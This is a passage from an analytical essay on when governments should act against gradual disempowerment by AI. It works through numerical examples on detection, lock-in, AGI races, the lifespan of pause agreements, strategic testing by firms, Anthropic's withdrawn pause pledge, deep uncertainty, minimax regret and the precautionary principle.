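A law that stops automation when too few people can work without software is effective only if someone enforces it. In the running example, the government always intervenes if it sees a sign of harm and can still act. A real government might do nothing, even if it sees the sign and has the legal power to respond.

Suppose a harmful drift always produces a clear sign, there is no lock-in and the cost doesn't rise, but the government acts on the sign only half the time. Waiting then costs 0.2 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 100), or 11.2. That is also the cost when the government always acts on a sign but has only a 50% chance of seeing one, since society loses 100 in either case. If w is the chance that a government acts on a sign while it still can, the expected cost of waiting is:

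20 − 17.6 × s(1 − q)w

Waiting is better than acting now only if s(1 − q)w is above about 45%. If each of the three factors is 80%, their product is 51%, which is enough, but if each is 75%, the product is only 42%. The partial measure described earlier, which costs 1 and gives the government a 72% chance of noticing harm in time, is better than acting now only if w is at least 71%.

A government's record on other problems may be a poor guide to w, the chance that it acts when the drift is harmful. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a harmful drift weakens governments' reasons to protect their citizens. A legislature that responds to four out of five ordinary scandals could therefore be much less likely to respond to such a drift.

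### When a series of decisions is not an option

Companies have a milder version of this problem. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that investing in stages doesn't by itself give a firm an option. Investing in stages is an advantage only if the firm really would stop after bad news.

The holder of a share option can easily decide when to abandon it, because the share price is public, nothing the holder does affects that price, and the contract ends on a fixed date. A firm developing a new technology learns mainly from its own efforts, and it keeps finding new things to try. A product that fails in one market might succeed in another, and a team that misses a technical target might reach it with another year's work. No result proves that the project can't succeed, so there is always a case for continuing. The managers who run a project also tend to want to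 continue it longer than the executives who compare it with other projects.

A firm can restore its option to abandon a project by setting the project's goals, deadline and grounds for stopping in advance. But it will then sometimes abandon a project that missed its original goal and led to a different valuable discovery. Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that critics who treated such difficulties as problems of implementation were ignoring a genuine trade-off.

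A benefits agency that automates its claims step by step, saying it can always go back, is in a similar position. If officials miss the software's mistakes in the first year, the supplier can offer a better model for the second. The agency has the option to go back only if it has settled beforehand which results would make it do so and who would decide. A government waiting for signs of disempowerment needs to settle the same questions in advance, because the evidence will rarely be conclusive and ministers can always ask for another year of data.

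### Why fear of a rival removes the reason to hold back

Even a determined government may hesitate to restrain AI while a rival country presses ahead. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence. Waiting in this model means holding back AI, not postponing an intervention. The first country to launch pays a cost I. If the system is safe, which has a probability of π, the countries divide a prize V, and the one that comes second gets a share z. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. The advantage of launching first over coming second is:

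(1 − 2z)πV − I

The cost of the catastrophe doesn't affect the advantage of launching first over coming second, because each country bears it whichever of them launches. Suppose the prize is 100, the launch costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, the country that comes second gets nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each country 200. Launching first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and coming second is worth −100. Each country would rather launch than let the other do so, even though launching has a negative expected value. If the catastrophe cost 400, the two values would be −160 and −200, and the advantage of launching would still be 40.

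Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 220 with these numbers, and up to 420 with the larger catastrophe. Holding back usually lets someone else make the first mistakes, but here those mistakes hurt both countries equally. A limited disaster that convinced everyone of the danger would therefore not slow the race unless it also led to new rules. It could even speed up the race if each country thought its own system was safer than its rival's. A country that believed its system was ten percentage points more likely to be safe would see an extra advantage of 20 in launching first, or 40 with the larger catastrophe.

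All this assumes that the rival will launch if the first country doesn't. If both held back, each would get 0, which is much better than −60. Tan defends the assumption for a race that is already under way. A 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, covers an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan also compares payoffs at a single moment and doesn't calculate the value of the option to wait. Tan's model explains why restraint is fragile but doesn't prove it impossible.

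The paper's remedies change the payoffs. One is to share the prize. With these numbers, the second country would have to receive at least about 48% of it to remove both countries' reason to launch too early. Another is a deposit that a country forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice what each country would lose in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

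The harm from gradual disempowerment is shared less evenly between countries. When a country automates its courts and benefits offices, its own citizens probably lose the most influence. If a country that held back suffered only a quarter of the damage in the example above, it would lose 25 by coming second, and launching first would no longer be attractive. Fear of the rival removes the reason to hold back only if at least 60% of the damage falls on the other country.

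Competition also makes postponing an intervention more tempting. Suppose that limiting delegation, whether now or later, means a country loses 6 by falling behind its rivals, on top of the usual loss of 12. Waiting is then better than acting now if the chance of noticing harm and acting in time is above about 12%, compared with 45% without the extra loss. An agreement that removed the extra loss would strengthen the case for acting early.

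### How long a leader can pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could stop developing AI before a rival overtook it. In the main scenario, the rival starts six months behind, computing power doubles every six months, and 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. The leader could then pause for 12 months, twice the length of its lead, because the rival has less left to copy as it catches up.

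However, the 12 months is an assumption. Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project's scenario and works backwards from it to get the 81%, which nobody has measured. A rival that was six months behind but relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. In the main scenario, a leader that paused for 36 months would be overtaken but still win the race to build AI that outperforms top experts.

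If both countries agree to pause, each needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes. The time available shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, even though the capability gap that inspectors can see stays the same. A rival that resumed at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but it would need only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

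In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth no more than 2.5 on average. But the less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring this requires. After 18.9 months, the agreement would no longer be worth joining, because monitoring would cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains by not racing.

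| Change to the example | Month until which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The payoffs are invented, so none of these dates is a forecast. The deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. When Gan replaces the invented risks with the scenario's own, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a threat to resume racing isn't credible at first. With those risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

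Something similar could happen within a single country. A parliament might keep its full legal power to reserve decisions for people but need more time every year to put that power into practice.

### Companies that choose what to test

Governments get much of their information about AI from the companies they may want to regulate. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a regulator deciding when to take an irreversible step, such as withdrawing a drug, and a company that wants it to wait longer. The company can't hide test results, but it chooses which tests to run and when, so it can deliberately remain ignorant.

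If the company never wants the regulator to act, it stays quiet while the regulator is willing to wait. When the regulator is about to act, the company runs a test just informative enough to stop it. Suppose the government in the running example has one last chance to intervene. It currently puts the probability of harm at 20% and will intervene if that probability is above 12%. The company designs a test that all harmless systems and 55% of harmful ones pass.

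A system passes this test 91% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability of harm to 12%, just low enough for the government to hold off. The company has reduced the chance of intervention from 100% to 9%. The government's expected cost is still 12, the same as without the test, whereas a fully accurate test would reduce it to 2.4. A regulator can therefore gain nothing from a test even when the results are honest and it interprets them correctly.

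The outcome is better if the company and the regulator partly agree. A drug company that would withdraw a clearly dangerous drug can credibly promise a full test later, because by then it will also want to know the answer, so the regulator has good reason to wait. A company that would never withdraw its product has no reason to keep such a promise. A company that wants the regulator to act sooner can end up disclosing everything at once, because otherwise the regulator would wait for the information it expected.

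Orlov and colleagues apply their model to drugs, product launches and the tests that the maker of the Taser stun gun used to reassure police departments. They don't discuss AI, but AI developers resemble these companies in that they test their own products and have some choice about what to look for. However, an AI company may be able to withhold a bad result unless the law requires disclosure, so the model could understate the problem.

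In the case of gradual disempowerment, the developer may know little more than anyone else about whether a state still depends on its citizens. A firm that sells software for officials to process claims might have more useful information, such as how often they overrule the software's recommendations. If the firm wanted to avoid a rule requiring human review, it could publish a study of how satisfied officials are with the software and never measure how many errors they catch.

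The obvious response is to have someone else choose the test. According to Orlov and colleagues, drug companies can benefit from handing trials to outside organisations, because this commits them to future testing. They predict that these trials will be more informative on average but come later. The delay matters if lock-in is possible, since even a perfectly accurate test can come too late to prevent it.

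### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

A government might also postpone a law because companies have promised to restrain themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules for more powerful models, used to include a promise to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its safety work fell behind what the models could do. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes how the company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept advancing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

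Kaplan's reason resembles Tan's argument, and it also suits the company's commercial interests. Whether it is correct depends partly on what happens after the leader finishes development. In Gan's scenario, which concerns countries, the leader pauses alone for 12 months and uses the time for safety research. If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, which would make Kaplan's claim badly wrong. The claim is close to the truth if the other country goes on to finish too, because the risk then falls only from 99% to 94%.

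Qi's own model, from a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that voluntary commitments can hold if rivals can observe them and detect breaches. Anthropic's pledge was public, but it didn't oblige any rival to hold back. The model also suggests a risk in replacing pledges with a compulsory delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it. In Qi's model, if companies can't improve a system during a three-month delay, they stop work three months sooner to avoid falling behind rivals, and release a worse system on the same date. A minimum quality standard prevents this if regulators can define one.

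The revision removed the advance promise to pause, which a waiting government would have relied on, although Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026. A government might have an 80% chance of noticing harm in time but depend on a company's pledge to stop. If the pledge has an even chance of still being in force by then, the overall chance of a response is 40%, which is too low to justify waiting.

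Laws are usually harder to abandon than company policies, but legislators change their minds too, as they did when the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. In theory, a regulator doesn't need to commit itself to the adaptive speed limits described earlier, because it never has a reason to replace them.

### Whether later governments will be better placed

Every change in the decider considered so far makes waiting worse, but a later government may also be more capable and better informed. It could have more experts, better tests and other countries' experience to draw on. This matters because nobody knows yet which policies would work.

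Suppose the intervention has an 80% chance of working if adopted today and a 90% chance if a later government adopts it. Acting now has an expected cost of 12 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 16. With certain detection and no lock-in, waiting has an expected cost of 20 − 15.6w, where w is the chance that the later government acts on the sign. Waiting is therefore better if w is above about 26%, compared with 45% when the policy always works. If the intervention has only a 60% chance of working today, acting now is no better than never acting, so waiting is better if there is any chance that a more capable government will act later.

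A more capable government isn't necessarily more willing to act, however. A later government that drew most of its revenue from AI might put the loss of citizens' influence at 10 instead of 100. It would not spend 12 to prevent that loss, even if it were certain the drift was harmful. Today's government, which puts the loss at 100, should then expect a loss of 20 from waiting, and better information would not reduce that. If the later government wanted more automation, its greater expertise and stronger legal powers would make things worse.

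A future government may care less about the loss for good reasons, for instance because citizens have tried the new arrangements and prefer them. If today's government prevented those citizens from changing the law, it would also take influence away from them. A government that distrusts its successor can more easily justify rules that keep citizens able to choose, such as a minimum number of trained officials, than rules that make the choice for them.

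How confident we must be in a successor also depends on the other risks. Suppose there is an 80% chance of detecting a harmful drift and a 30% chance of lock-in. The successor then needs a 46% chance of acting if its policy is better than today's, as in the example above, and an 81% chance if the policy always works, now or later.

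## Deciding when probabilities and losses cannot be estimated

A government can work out how much to trust its successor only if it can estimate everything else, including the probability of harm and the size of the loss. It may be unable to do this for gradual disempowerment. Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people can't estimate or agree on the probabilities, the possible outcomes or their values.

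### A probability with no agreed basis

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but no such record supports the 20% in the running example.

Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of harm then depends on how the possibilities are listed. If a government lists one harmful drift and one harmless one, the probability of harm is 50%. If it splits the harmful drift into harm through the economy, the state and culture, the probability rises to 75% without any new evidence.

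People also treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In the Ellsberg paradox, a thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all yellow or all black. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one in three, than on yellow. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. A government with the same attitude might plan for the highest probability of harm that it considers plausible. It would act now if that probability were above about 17%, given a detection probability of 50% and a lock-in probability of 30%. But officials who can't agree on a probability may not agree on the highest plausible one either.

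### Losses with no clear upper limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how very unlikely disasters can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose people know that future consumption growth follows a bell curve but must estimate the curve's width from limited data. Because the curve may be wider than it looks, they must treat extreme outcomes as more likely than they would if they knew the width. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an extreme event falls slowly as the event gets worse.

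An additional unit of consumption is worth more to people as they become poorer. In Weitzman's model, this value rises faster than the probability of disasters falls as the disasters get worse. The expected value of an additional unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

An infinite value is no use for policy, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. The result is then finite but depends heavily on that payment. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, and v the value of civilisation as a multiple of annual consumption. With the degree of risk aversion that Weitzman uses, society should be willing to give up this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

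vp / (1 + vp)

For a probability of 0.5% and a v of 1,000, Weitzman's formula gives 83%. If v is 100, roughly the usual estimate for a single person's life, it gives 33%, and if v is 10,000, it gives 98%. Weitzman thinks the best anyone can hope to do is estimate v to within a factor of ten.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He points out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it is to hit. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Even with a fat tail, the expected loss stays finite unless the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus found that the distribution of historical collapses in consumption was not fat-tailed enough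 for the theorem to apply.

He also suggests checking whether a decision stops changing as the analysis takes in more extreme events. Planners who have prepared for the worst earthquake in a century can check whether the worst in a thousand years would make them build further from the fault. In the running example, a 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. If a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, it adds only 1, and the next adds 0.1. The total never exceeds about 11.1, so a government that had to decide now or never would not pay 12. But if each loss is only ten times less likely than the one before, each adds another 10. The second brings the total to 20, which is enough to justify acting, and the total keeps growing without limit as larger losses are included.

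Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Weitzman had already conceded that ignoring the worst outcomes removes it, but objected that the answer then depends on which outcomes the analyst ignores. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus agrees that extreme events are sometimes very important and that analysts must take care to include them.

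The historical evidence that reassures Nordhaus doesn't exist for gradual disempowerment. Weitzman drew on 22 published studies to estimate a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries, and he still called these figures "wildly uncertain". People have a limited amount of influence to lose, but that doesn't necessarily limit the loss, because the influence could be enormously valuable if all later generations would have wanted it.

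Nordhaus also objects that the theorem does not cover what a policy can achieve, and this objection is more useful to a government. A disaster that no policy can prevent is no reason to prefer one policy to another. If a harmful drift would add a million to the loss whether or not the government intervened, that million would cancel out of the comparison. A government should therefore ask how much of the worst loss its intervention would prevent.

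### When people's values change

The size of the loss also depends on whose values are used to measure it, and relying on AI may change people's values. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) separates two effects of relying on an AI adviser. In the first, people keep their goals but lose some of the power to pursue them. For example, someone who has followed an app's directions for a year still wants to reach the same places but can no longer find the way alone. In the second, people can still get what they want, but the relationship with the AI has changed what they want.

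The paper models only the first effect. It measures the loss against the goals people had before they began to rely on the AI, and leaves changes in those goals to future research. This standard is clear when goals stay the same. A test without the app can also reveal the loss, because the driver will get lost. But a driver who now wants to go wherever the app suggests might pass the same test.

Citizens who rely on AI might come to put the loss in the running example at 10 instead of 100, as the later government described above did. The expected loss would then fall from 20 to 2. If the government had to choose between intervening for 12 and never intervening, it would intervene only if it gave today's values at least 56% of the weight. Forecasts of AI progress cannot determine how much weight today's values should get.

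Neither today's citizens nor later ones have an obvious right to decide. Later citizens may prefer the new arrangements for good reasons, or they may be content only because the systems they depend on encouraged them to be. How their values changed matters, especially whether they could compare alternatives and whether whoever influenced them stood to gain. People might also come to value their influence more once they have lost it.

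### Break-even analysis

A government that cannot estimate the probability of harm can use break-even analysis. It works out how high the probability would have to be to justify acting, then asks whether the actual probability could plausibly be that high.

If the only alternative to acting now is never to act, the break-even probability of harm is 12%, as before. The option of waiting raises it. With a 50% chance of detection and a 30% chance of lock-in, waiting has an expected cost of 69.2 times the probability of harm, so acting now is better if that probability is above about 17%. The partial measure described earlier costs 1, raises the chance of detection to 80% and lowers the chance of lock-in to 10%. The expected cost of waiting is then 1 plus 36.6 times the probability of harm, so the break-even probability rises to 30%. The table shows how the results depend on the size of the loss.

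| Loss from a harmful drift | Partial measure is better than simply waiting above | Acting now is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 49% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 200 | 1.4% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% |

Break-even analysis is useful because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. With a loss of 100, an official who puts the probability of harm at 5% and one who puts it at 25% should both choose the partial measure, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If their estimates were 25% and 40%, they would need to settle it, because they should then choose different options.

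Break-even analysis is less useful when the loss is open-ended. As the loss grows, the break-even probability approaches zero, so almost any suspicion would justify intervening. The calculation also still depends on the chances of detection and lock-in, so a government that misjudges its ability to detect harm will get the wrong break-even point.

### Minimax regret

Another method, the minimax regret rule, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the option that would have been best, given how things turn out. The rule doesn't use the probability of harm.

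If the drift is harmful, acting now costs 12, the lowest cost available. Waiting costs 0.5 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 12) + 0.5 × 100 = 69.2, so its regret is 57.2. If the drift is harmless, waiting costs nothing and acting now has a regret of 12. Under the rule, acting now is therefore the better choice. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an intervention that costs 60.

| Option | Cost if the drift is harmful | Cost if it is harmless | Maximum regret | Maximum regret if intervening costs 60 |
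|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Wait | 69.2 | 0 | 57.2 | 26 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 88 | 40 |
| Take the partial measure, then wait | 37.6 | 1 | 25.6 | 12.2 |

The choice between acting now and waiting reverses once the intervention costs more than about 39, so it is reversed at a cost of 60. If the partial measure is available, it has the smallest maximum regret once the intervention costs more than about 23.

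The rule suits a government that can describe what might go wrong but not how likely it is. But ignoring the probability of harm can lead to poor choices. If acting now costs 12, the rule recommends it whether the chance of a harmful drift is one in five or one in a million. If acting now costs 60, the rule ranks waiting above it even when harm is 90% likely and waiting would cost 77 on average. New evidence can't change the recommendation unless it establishes with certainty whether the drift is harmful.

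The rule also needs a figure for the loss, and the regrets in the table depend on the chances of detection and lock-in. If those chances are unknown too, the worst result of waiting is the full loss of 100, with a regret of 88. Acting now is then preferable to waiting if it costs less than 50. The adaptive speed limits described earlier also have a worst-case guarantee, but it compares society's result with what a regulator would have achieved.

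A stranger problem is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the intervention costs 60 and the government is choosing only between acting now and waiting. Under the rule, it should wait. Someone then proposes a total ban on AI, which would cost 5 if the drift is harmful and 90 if it is harmless. The ban has the largest maximum regret, 90, so the government should not choose it. But its low cost in the harmful case raises the maximum regret of waiting to 81, while that of acting now stays at 60. The government should now act, even though the costs of acting and waiting are the same as before.

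### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence, but people use the name for very different rules. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious damage threatens. A French law of 1995 similarly refers to measures "at an acceptable cost".

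A strong version of the precautionary principle requires protective action whenever serious harm is possible, or forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. In the running example, under the weak version, a minister should not reject the intervention merely because nobody has proved that the drift is harmful, but can still conclude that waiting costs less. The strong version requires the intervention even if harm is only 1% likely, when the government would pay 12 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

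In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask when economic theory supports precaution. In their model, people consume something that may be toxic, and any damage depends on their total consumption. Research will reveal more about the danger before they decide how much to consume later. Gollier and colleagues compare two strategies: "learn then act", which postpones sacrifices until the evidence arrives, and "act then learn", which cuts consumption now.

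The prospect of research has two opposite effects on how cautious people are today. People expect to make better decisions later, so they have less need to make sacrifices now. But their future becomes less predictable, because they will consume more after good news and less after bad news. People who are prudent in the economic sense set more aside now when the future is riskier. If v is the value people get from consumption, risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″. When the danger has only two possible levels, expecting better evidence leads to more caution today for all odds only if P is at least 2A.

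This condition is demanding. In the most common type of model, it holds only if relative risk aversion is at most 1, which means that doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an additional unit by no more than half. Estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100. Weitzman considers 2 plausible, and at that value the prospect of research would be a reason for less caution today, unless the damage is irreversible.

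Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. In a numerical example with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of research lowers today's consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people can't remove the substance later. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the effects of expected research and irreversibility conflict, and more research can lead to either more or less caution. The paper therefore supports precaution only under certain conditions. It also suggests that expecting better evidence can be a good reason to postpone a measure, which the Rio wording seems to rule out unless "cost-effective" already takes the value of waiting into account.

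Precaution can also be abused. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can use the principle for demagogy or protectionism. For example, a government could ban foreign AI companies to protect domestic ones, but claim that the ban was meant to defend human influence.

### When precaution condemns both choices

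The strong version can also forbid every option. A law reserving decisions for people gives officials new powers, which they might use to entrench themselves. If intervening and leaving AI alone could each lead to a permanent loss of political freedom, a rule against every possible catastrophe forbids the government to do either. Weitzman raises a similar difficulty when he asks whether precaution, taken too literally, would "freeze all progress", and how to compare the extreme risks of climate change with those of remedies such as geoengineering.

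Suppose that in the running example the intervention itself has a probability r of causing a loss of 100. Acting now then costs 12 + 100r. Waiting costs 13.8 + 7r, because there is a 7% chance that the government intervenes later. Waiting is better if r is above about 2%. If both possible losses are so large that the price of the policy no longer matters, this threshold rises to about 14%. The choice then depends on which catastrophe is more likely, so an enormous possible loss is not enough to justify intervening. The government may have no good estimate of either probability.

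Supporters of strong precaution can reply that the rule applies only to new activities, so AI must be shown to be safe but existing human institutions need not be. This reply is less clear now that agencies have begun to automate, because software makes some decisions that people used to make, and restoring human review would also be a change. Weak precaution avoids this problem by leaving the government free to compare the dangers of both courses, but for the same reason it doesn't determine which one to choose.

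### Combining the methods

In their Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI rules because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. They consider alternatives including break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle, and recommend using several of them together.

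Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, given the possible harm. They also want governments to treat regulation as an investment they can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They say governments should monitor the effects of their rules and developments in AI, and be willing to reopen decisions when new information arrives. They take the idea of a standard measure of regulatory risk from environmental regulation, and call for more rigorous qualitative reasoning where numbers are unavailable.

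Rinehart also treats regulation as a real option, but uses the idea to argue for holding back. The main difference is that Gibson and Tang start with caution because the possible harm is large, and use flexibility to correct a rule that proves too strict.

Caution and flexibility are compatible when a policy is easy to undo. If the intervention costs 60 but the government can recover 57% of that when the drift proves harmless, the maximum regret of acting now falls from 60 to about 26, the same as for waiting. With a larger refund, the minimax regret rule favors acting now. If the government can recover only a little, early action gives up much of the flexibility that Gibson and Tang want to preserve, and their two recommendations conflict.

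Their approach also depends on information that may never come. If it doesn't, the policy a government first chose as cautious could remain in force indefinitely, whether that policy restricted AI or left it alone.
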